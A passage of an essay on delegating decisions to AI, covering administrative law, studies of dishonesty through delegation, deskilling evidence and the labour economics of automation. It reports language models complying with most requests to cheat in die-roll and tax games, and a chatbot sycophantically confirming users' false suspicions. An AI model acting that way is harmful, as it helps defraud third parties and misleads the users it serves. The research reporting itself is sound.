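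Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major significance. For the benefits agency, lawmakers would therefore have to decide how much worse it is to cut off an entitled family than to overpay another, rather than leave that to the software's default settings. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empower them, and by analogy the limits of a machine's authority should not be left to the machine.

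Courts that cannot judge whether an agency's decision was correct can still check how the agency reached it. They ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than a justification made up afterwards. This standard is hard for a language model to meet, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting AI systems will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until they do, officials have one advantage, which is that a court can question them under oath and a legislature can hold them to account.

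Agencies must also invite public comment on new rules and give people a fair process in individual cases. How much process depends partly on how much harm an error would do. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments, because a family might have nothing to live on while it waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. On that reasoning, the mother in the benefits case should get her hearing before the fourteen days run out, whether an officer or a machine proposed to stop the payments.

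## What does delegating do to the person who delegates?

A bad delegated decision mostly harms the person it is about, like the mother or the nurse, but delegating can also change the person who delegates. A benefits manager who tells a system to cut waste may get results he would have been ashamed to ask his staff for, and an officer who stops deciding cases may forget how to decide them. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly in short experiments. They have fairly strong evidence that some ways of delegating make people less honest, at least in simple games. The evidence on ability is mixed, and the effect seems to depend a lot on how people use the machine.

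### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. Reporting a six every time paid 60 cents, while honest reporting paid about 35 on average. The gain from lying is small, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

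In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported its own die rolls. The other three had a machine report for them, and each group instructed the machine in a different way.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each of the six results | about 75% |
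| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, had the same four groups but let everyone in the three machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and they were about as dishonest as the people who had been given no choice.

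The proposed explanation is that people give up some profit to avoid seeing themselves as liars. Writing a rule means spelling out the lie, such as "when the die shows 1, report 6". Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money without stating the lie, and can tell herself that the machine chose how to earn it.

This probably explains much of the difference between the rules and the dial, but two results don't fit it neatly. First, honesty had already fallen to about 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. People seem to find a lie easier when something else tells it, even if they dictate every word. Second, when participants in a later experiment wrote instructions in ordinary language, which can be as vague as the writer likes, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating (outside raters put it at 40 per cent).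 That is much closer to the result for rules than for the dial. Perhaps people writing instructions have to put what they want into words, whereas the dial gives them respectable wording to choose from. Some participants may also have chosen a middle setting on the dial without thinking of it as lying.

Köbis and colleagues then compared how people and machines respond to dishonest requests. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a machine, and in the die-roll game these people asked for about as much cheating from either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, human agents complied with 42 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although they could earn a bonus by obeying. The language model GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. In another game, where participants had to declare income that carried a 35 per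 cent tax, payable to the Red Cross, the human agents complied with 26 per cent of such requests and the machine with 61 per cent.

Delegating to machines instead of people can increase cheating even if nobody's intentions change, because a manager who replaces his staff loses the people who might have refused him. If 100 managers ask for maximum cheating, 42 would get it from subordinates who behave like the human agents in the die-roll game, and 93 would get it from machines like GPT-4.

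The researchers also tested whether warnings would stop the machines from cheating. They tried a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. Most of the warnings reduced cheating, and the flat ban at the end of the request worked best. This is inconvenient because somebody has to foresee each form of cheating and ban it. The warnings worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are old by late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to current systems. The results for rules, examples and the dial may stay relevant longer, because they concern what people asked for.

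The die-roll game doesn't show how readily people would exploit ambiguity. A roll has one true result, so anyone who knows it can tell an honest report from a lie. But the question of whether the father lives with the family has no single true answer, so a system told to save money could decide against the mother in every doubtful case without misstating any facts. Participants in the game also had no career at stake and no colleagues who might collude with them or report them. In the tax game, cheating did at least have a victim that participants said they cared about.

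For the benefits agency, "reduce waste" is more like the dial than the rule. A director who would never sign an order to cut off entitled families can set a savings target that has the same effect. He would find this harder if he had to write down how many entitled families the agency may cut off for each overpayment it prevents. Köbis and colleagues similarly advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction, and they recommend letting people decline to delegate. In both the die-roll and the tax experiments with written instructions, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

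### The person kept for emergencies

The classic account of lost ability is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered operators who watch an automated industrial plant and take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to handle the situations the designers could not foresee. Those situations demand more skill than the routine running of the plant, but operators acquired their skill through that routine work, which is now automated. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors don't have that experience.

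A better machine makes this problem worse. Suppose the benefits officer used to decide 40 doubtful cases a week, and a new system passes her only the hardest one each week. She now decides 52 cases a year, which used to take her a little over a week, and all of them are strange. If engineers improve the system until it passes her only one case a month, she gets less than two days of her old practice in a year.

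The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they used AI for some patients and found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it.

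If AI caused that fall in detection, it matters because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop cancer later. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may already have been falling for another reason.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, as reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's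 results differed significantly between the first and last periods.

Both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be real but temporary. Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and a doctor might carry that habit over to the next patient and later drop it. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

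The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss: the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors also gained experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. And all 13 doctors kept examining patients throughout, with the AI only pointing things out, whereas Bainbridge was worried about people who hand over the whole task.

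### Learning with the answer at hand

Deskilling also includes never acquiring an ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored about four points lower out of 27 on the quiz, a difference Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

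Four of the assistant's users had it write everything, and they averaged 19.5 minutes and a score of 39 per cent. Seven asked it only to explain concepts, and they averaged 22 minutes and 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the seven may have been more able or more curious to begin with. But if asking for explanations did improve their understanding, it took them only two and a half minutes longer.

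Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in larger experiments on fractions and reading, with 1,222 people in all. In the better controlled of their two fractions experiments, participants practised with or without GPT-5, a more recent OpenAI model, in a session of about fifteen minutes. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had practised with the AI solved 71 per cent of them, and the others solved 77 per cent. Among those who had used the AI, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without it. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the drop may come from people who could have solved a problem but didn't bother. Liu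 and colleagues regard this loss of persistence as a harm in itself.

Other trials have found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average student above 61 per cent of their peers, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. But the same paper reports an experiment by Barcaui in which students who used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

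Some studies find hardly any effect. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a game held an average of 27 of 64 discs with AI help and 22 without it. In later rounds without AI, players who had received help did no better or worse than the others. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program. On average, AI made no statistically significant difference to exam results, though results varied widely between studies. Three of the ten studies let students use AI during the exam, so their results show little about what the students could do alone.

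These results make more sense if the effect of delegating depends on how much of the thinking people still do. Again and again, those who asked for explanations did better afterwards than those who asked for answers. Participants chose how to use the machine, so this could partly reflect what sort of people they were. *AI Cosmos* (2026) offers some evidence that design matters too. In a small trial run by its own developers, an assistant built for teaching produced larger immediate gains than an ordinary one.

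*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments do not establish lasting loss of skill. It adds that none of the studies it reviews tests whether people can still check claims by themselves some time after working with AI, which is the ability oversight most needs. Employers can also easily overestimate staff who work with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's speed at logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did later without it. An agency that promotes trainees based on their assisted work could end up with an appeals desk staffed by people who have never decided a hard case themselves.

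### Asking a machine what to think of people

People also ask chatbots questions with no clear right answer, such as whether a friend has treated them badly or what to say to a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and rated each form of it from none to severe.

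Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Typically, the chatbot enthusiastically agreed with something the user already suspected, for example that relatives were spying on her. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Some users asked the chatbot to write romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them, and came back for the next. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

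The study found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users seemed to have taken on a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message the chatbot had written and said "it wasn't me". These are probably undercounts, because users may not come back to report what happened. The study detected no case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't her own, but such cases would be hard to spot, since someone who has adopted a machine's values may see nothing to regret.

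Another Claude model did the rating. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. Small errors also matter more when the event is rare. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the large difference between topics.

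Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may sometimes want to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice may be doing what she values. But a chatbot that calls someone's sister "toxic" is in a worse position to judge than the doctor, because it has heard only one side of the quarrel.

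### Does moral skill need practice?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people can lose moral skill much as craftsmen lost manual skill to machinery. Following Aristotle, she holds that people can't learn to judge well from principles alone, and need repeated practice at seeing what particular situations call for. If machines deal with those situations, people get less practice. Her examples include war and the care of people who depend on others. Someone who looks after a demanding parent may learn patience by doing it, and she would miss that chance if a care robot did the work for her.

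This would be hard to test directly, because moral skill has no measure equivalent to a detection rate. The experiments with programmers give it some indirect support. But practice teaches little without feedback, as the bail judges showed when most of them overruled an algorithm badly despite years on the bench. An officer who never hears what happened to the families she cut off may learn very little from decades of practice.

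Keeping officers in practice on real cases can also harm families for the sake of the officers' skill and character. Suppose again that officers wrongly stop the payments of 60 entitled families in every thousand and the machine wrongly stops 30. If officers decide every tenth case to keep in practice, three more families per thousand lose their money. The agency could avoid this by having officers decide those cases as an exercise before they see the machine's answer, and then investigating the disagreements. Airlines similarly have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. The exercise would take staff time, but no family would lose its income because of it, and officers would get feedback that they seldom get now.

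Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that people would still need to learn even if an AI could carry out any task flawlessly once somebody had specified the goal and the limits. They would have to choose the goals, give reasons for decisions, challenge them, refuse or change the arrangement, and take part in the activities through which they learn to do all this. This need would remain as machines improved, whereas the need for skills in case the machine failed would shrink. Yao grants that tasks and skills become obsolete, as grinding grain has for most people. But a student who writes an essay also learns what counts as evidence, which she doesn't learn by receiving a perfect essay.

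The argument assumes, as Yao says openly, that the perfect machine has no authority to decide the goals. Anyone who thinks machines should eventually choose the goals too will reject that assumption. For those who want people to keep that choice, the argument is a good one, because people can't exercise an authority they no longer understand. For example, a parliament that sets the balance between wrongful stops and overpayments needs some members who know what each does to a family.

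### What about mental arithmetic?

One objection is that people have lost skills to machines before and been better off. Few adults can do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about navigation. Someone with GPS who can't steer by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants.

People can lose many skills to machines without harm. The loss matters when they need the skill to check a machine's decision, contest it or start making it themselves again. People who rely on calculators can still do all three easily. A shopper who is charged €400 for four €10 items can tell the total is wrong without knowing long division. If the shopkeeper disagrees, they can check it on a second calculator, because everyone accepts the same standard for the right answer. And if calculators disappeared, people could relearn the old methods from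 a schoolbook.

Programming is a less comfortable case, because AI users did worse on a quiz of the skills a person needs to supervise machine-written code. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind it. They left out remembering the exact way to write a command, which they expect to matter less as AI writes more code.

Relying on the system in the benefits office is even less like using a calculator. To check its figure of 0.83, an officer needs to know how separated parents live, including that a father may stay over to look after a sick child. A second system trained on the same records might make the same mistake. To contest the decision, the mother needs an adviser or official who understands the rule and can explain which facts count. She doesn't need to know statistics. As Yao argues, a society can spread such abilities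 among many people, as long as those affected can reach someone who has them.

Taking the decision back requires the most skill, and people may not notice that they have lost that skill until they try. Suppose the agency decides 4,000 doubtful cases a month and a trained officer can decide 100 of them properly. Without the system, it would need 40 officers. If it has kept five to hear appeals, switching the system off would leave 3,500 families a month without a decision, so the agency can't switch it off even if the law allows it. It could train 35 more officers, but after enough years the people who knew how to decide these cases by hand will have retired, and the agency will have to find someone else to teach the new officers.

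## Who gains and who loses when machines replace judgement instead of supporting it?

When 40 officers decided the agency's doubtful cases, they could have stopped the work by striking, so the agency had to listen if they asked for more pay or objected to a rule. Now that a system decides the cases and only five officers remain to hear appeals, a strike would barely slow the work. The other 35 have lost their jobs, and those who remain have lost most of their bargaining power. The company that supplies the system has gained bargaining power, because the agency can no longer manage without the system.

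### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson built "The Turing Trap" around this kind of change. His argument runs roughly:

1. A machine that does what workers already do is a substitute for them, so employers need them less.
2. Workers whom employers need less can insist on less, so more of the income goes to the owners of the machines.
3. Wealth tends to bring political power, so the workers also lose influence over the rules that decide how everyone shares the income.
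4. Researchers, managers and governments all have reasons to favour substitution, so there will be too much of it.

This leads to the trap, a state in which people without power cannot improve their position. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but he worries that people who lived on such a share could do little if those in control decided to cut it.

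The second step relies on the idea from the economics of contracts that whoever controls something a business can't do without has power over that business. A benefits officer's knowledge of how separated families live is such an asset, and the agency can't own it. No single person can hold all the knowledge that even a medium-sized organisation needs, so the power that comes with it has been spread among many people. But if a system learns from the officers' past decisions, the agency or the supplier owns a copy of the officers' knowledge.

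In the fourth step of his argument, Brynjolfsson says each group has its own motive for replacing people with machines. Researchers like copying human skills because people have already shown that the task is possible. Managers can replace a person with a machine on one task and measure the saving, without reorganising the business. American tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and a firm with no employees pays no payroll tax.

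The third step is the least certain. Pensioners can't strike, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. So people can keep political influence without being useful to an employer, at least while elections decide who governs. However, nearly everyone expects to become a pensioner, and displaced workers might lack that advantage.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. He imagines engineers who automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had free pots and horse-drawn carts, but they would still have had ancient medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is a good argument for making new things instead of cheaper versions of old ones, but it is less clearly an argument for augmentation, because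 a machine that discovered a new drug without human help would also create something new.

### Is imitation a design mistake?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in their book *Power and Progress* that a technology can develop in several directions, and that people choose which one it takes. In June 2026, responding in Social Europe to the Pope's encyclical on AI, Acemoglu argued that the AI industry has chosen a less productive direction. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error in the physical and social world, while AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data. He argues that it is wasteful to make one imitate the other when they differ so much. He would prefer machines that do what people cannot, so that people can do more. For example, electricians would have AI diagnostics, and nurses would consult AI when interpreting symptoms.

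Acemoglu's argument weakens if the differences between people and machines shrink. He says that AI models have yet to show genuine creativity, and a reader who thinks they have shown some, or soon will, has less reason to expect imitation to fail. Differences alone also don't ensure that people and machines work well together. In experiments where they decided the same question together, they usually did worse than the better of the two alone, so a complementary design has to give people a part they are good at.

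A machine that copies a human skill can also be valuable because the skill is scarce. A nurse who consults AI about symptoms is using a machine for something physicians do. Acemoglu gives this as an example of technology complementing people, but three other economists use almost the same case to defend automation.

### One job, two tasks

Economists on both sides use a task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that either a person or a machine can do. Automating one task takes work away from the people who did it. It also makes the product cheaper and may increase demand for people to do the remaining tasks. Whether workers gain overall depends partly on who can do those tasks.

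*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) takes a model of this kind from Acemoglu and changes one assumption. In the new version, a job consists of two tasks, and each unit of output needs both. Only specialists do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. The model is algebraic, but it is easier to follow with numbers that satisfy its conditions.

Suppose there are 100 specialists and 200 other workers. A specialist who divides her day between the two tasks produces goods worth 100, and if employers compete for her, she can earn up to 100. The others are so poor at the first task that nobody hires them, and they earn 60 working for themselves, which is also what a specialist could earn outside the industry. Now a machine takes over the first task. Each worker can spend the whole day on the second, which would double output to 200. But dividing the job between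 a person and a machine causes mistakes and delays that cost 40 per cent of this, and the machine itself costs 30 per cent of what remains:

200 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 84.

All 300 people can now do the job, and if employers have to compete for them, each can earn up to 84. The specialists lose 16 each and the others gain 24, so total earnings rise from 22,000 to 25,200 and inequality falls. Agrawal and his co-authors call this outcome the Turing Transformation.

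Acemoglu's version of the model had only specialists. With the same numbers, the machine reduces the value of each worker's day from 100 to 84, and nobody gains from installing it. But it can still hurt the specialists, because an employer could threaten to buy the machine, pay each worker 60 and keep 24. To prevent this, the specialists have to leave the employer at least 24 of the 100, so they can earn no more than 76 even though the machine is never used.

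The two versions lead to opposite conclusions mainly because they differ on how many people could do a job if it no longer required its scarce skill. In medicine, law and translation there may be many such people. But the hopeful version also depends on customers buying whatever the 300 workers make. In the example, output rises from 10,000 to 36,000 before subtracting the cost of the machine. If customers want only twice as much as before, employers won't need all 300 people, and pay will fall towards 60.

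London's taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and then phones let anyone find their way around. Taxi drivers' wages fell, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, but many more people could drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. These figures don't include the Uber drivers' hours or earnings, so they are stronger evidence that more people could get the work than that the jobs were better.

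*The Turing Transformation* also describes a study, which Brynjolfsson himself co-wrote, of a call centre where AI suggested what support staff should say. The AI imitated the skill of the best workers. The newest and least productive staff, who lacked that skill, improved a great deal, while the best hardly improved at all.

Personal computers had the opposite effect, which is a difficulty for those who favour augmenting people over replacing them. They came out of Engelbart's tradition and did things that people could not, but they mostly made well-educated, well-paid people more productive and displaced bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers doing routine tasks. The designer's intention is therefore a poor guide to who gains. Whose skill the machine copies matters more, as does whether the people who take up the remaining work can keep some of the proceeds.

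### Who gets the other fifty?

Suppose it costs 100 for a physician to diagnose a patient, and 50 for a nurse to do so with a diagnostic system (35 for the nurse's time and 15 for the system). This automates the physician's work, because a machine makes the diagnosis in her place, but it augments the nurse, who can now do work that was previously closed to her. If the nurse and the system together are as accurate as the physician, the change saves 50 per case, which could go to any of four parties.

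| Who gets the saving | Patient pays | Nurse receives | Vendor receives | Clinic keeps | When this is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 | Clinics compete for patients, and several vendors sell similar systems |
| Nurses | 100 | 85 | 15 | 0 | Few nurses have a licence to use the system |
| The clinic | 100 | 35 | 15 | 50 | The clinic has no local rival |
| The vendor | 100 | 35 | 65 | 0 | Regulators have approved only one system |

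In practice several of them would share the 50, and those that are harder for the others to replace can claim more. If an insurer pays a fixed fee of 100 whoever makes the diagnosis, the clinic may keep the 50 even with competitors nearby. If a regulator approves a second system, the vendor may have to cut its price. Neither decision changes how the system works or how much of the physician's judgement it replaces.

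The division can also change later. A vendor might charge 15 at first and raise its price once the clinic has laid off its physicians. As long as the clinic can hire a physician for 100, the vendor can't charge more than 65. If the local physicians have retired or moved away, the vendor no longer faces that limit.

*The Turing Transformation* leaves open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to take the gains, even from the workers most likely to benefit. If they do, the nurse's new abilities may not raise her pay. Where physicians are scarce and patients are waiting, the physician can spend her time on harder cases, but elsewhere she may have to accept lower pay.

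So far the example has assumed equal accuracy. Now suppose the nurse and the system make one additional serious mistake per hundred cases, and each such mistake does harm worth 3,000 to the patient. The added harm averages 30 per case, which leaves a real saving of only 20. If the clinic cuts its price from 100 to 80, the average patient saves 20 but bears 30 in extra risk. Patients are then worse off by 10 per case, while the clinic, the nurse and the vendor share a gain of 30. The clinic's accounts would show lower prices and higher earnings but not the harm to patients, so someone who looked only at the accounts might conclude that everyone had gained.

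### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones.

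Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the records show no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Firms did not dismiss young workers in exposed jobs more often, but they hired fewer of them. The gap has also grown, from 15 per cent in July 2025 by the same measure. (Earlier versions of the study led with figures of 13 and 16 per cent, but these came from a different calculation.)

The researchers used data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates requests that hand over a task from requests in which the user works on it with the machine. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. There was no similar fall where people mainly work with the machine, and among workers in their forties and older, employment grew slightly faster in those occupations. The first step of the Turing Trap predicts this pattern. There is less evidence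 for the second step, since base pay has changed little with exposure to AI. However, the records leave out bonuses and shares, and employers may take years to adjust salaries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The firms in the payroll data are also larger than average. A national survey covering 2022 to 2024 showed a gap of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

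Interest rates are one rival explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026), whom the *Canaries* paper cites for this possibility, argued that the "canaries" diagnosis was flawed. But the gap hardly changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates peaked.

Remote work is a more serious rival to AI as an explanation for juniors' smaller share of new hires. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Each kind of exposure, taken separately, predicts a smaller share of juniors among new hires. When both were included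 in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

They suggest that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers prefer people who already know the job. They estimate that by 2025 about one in every 20 new financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a senior, relative to hiring of carpenters. They studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, so they don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on work in general.

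Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. They also found slower growth in young people's employment in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and file clerk. It is hard to say which team's result should count for more, because they used different data and one defined "junior" by age while the other used the position and the worker's history. The two explanations may also depend on each other. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could read. Firms might then have cut junior hiring first because of remote work and later because of AI.

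Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly either. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment where remote work was more available.

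Their finding is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a warehouse still counts as employed. In the payroll records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, since growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. But if many young people are taking jobs they wanted less, the unemployment rate won't reflect that loss.

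Other evidence is mixed. Bertheau (2026), in *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?*, discusses a French study in which permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. That is evidence against the view that AI simply replaces entry-level workers, but firms that are already growing can better afford AI, and a firm that grows by taking customers from its rivals may cause them to hire less.

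Together, these studies make it likely that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. AI may well be part of the reason, but nobody has established how large a part. If the decline continues, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts.

### The people being judged

Workers are only some of the people affected. Whether a patient gains from a diagnostic system depends on the alternative. Suppose a good physician is right in 85 cases out of 100, the system in 80, and a patient guessing alone in 50. A patient who can see the physician loses slightly by switching to the system, but one who lives three hours from the nearest clinic and would otherwise guess gains a great deal. Tenants who can't afford a lawyer and small exporters who can't pay a translator gain in the same way. *The Turing Transformation* cites a finding that machine translation increased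 sellers' exports on eBay by 17.5 per cent.

The best argument for machines that replace experts is that they could help people who never see a physician, for whom a tool that only assists physicians does little. This gain could shrink over time if a government used the system as a reason not to open a clinic. Patients in remote areas would then have to rely on the system permanently, while richer patients kept their physicians.

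People already under official scrutiny, by contrast, can't ignore the machine's answer. Officials can also judge them more often when each judgement costs less. Suppose officers review each of 1,000 families entitled to benefits once a year and wrongly stop payments to 60. A machine makes this mistake in only 30 of every 1,000 reviews, but it is so cheap that the agency reviews every family each month. That makes 12,000 reviews and 360 wrongful stops a year, six times as many as the officers made, even though the machine's error rate is half theirs.

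If those errors were random, about 31 per cent of the families would experience at least one in a year. If they came from mixed-up records, they would affect far fewer families, but some might lose their payments repeatedly. In both cases the errors fall only on people who claim benefits, although taxpayers who never claim benefits also share the savings.

A clinic that makes too many mistakes may lose patients, but families can't take their claim to another benefits agency. An agency that counts only its own costs therefore has little reason to limit the number of reviews. It would have more reason if it had to compensate families for each wrongful stop. At 500 per error, the 360 wrongful stops would cost it 180,000 a year, compared with 30,000 for the officers' 60. The agency might then decide that monthly reviews weren't worth it, or have a person phone the family before stopping a benefit.

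### Can governments favour augmentation?

Brynjolfsson wants to remove the incentives that favour replacing people more than the benefits justify, without slowing technology down. Tax is the clearest case. Suppose a worker costs her employer 100, of which 25 goes to the government in tax, and a lightly taxed machine can do the same work for 90. The employer saves 10 by switching, but the government loses 25 unless she soon finds a similar job. If both were taxed equally, the employer might have kept her. Brynjolfsson suggests taxing income from labour and capital equally, or even favouring wages, for example by expanding the tax credit for low-paid workers. He would also subsidise training, which firms neglect because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

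He concedes that officials probably cannot tell in advance which technologies will augment people and which will replace them. Most do some of each, and if an official asked how to classify the clinic's diagnostic system, the physician and the nurse would give different answers. Agrawal and his co-authors go further and reject the distinction as a guide for policy.

Brynjolfsson proposes broad incentives, much as a carbon tax encourages clean energy without choosing among technologies. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can measure augmentation the way inspectors can measure how much coal a power station burns. A lower tax on wages doesn't require such a measurement, but it also protects dull and dangerous jobs that would be better left to machines.

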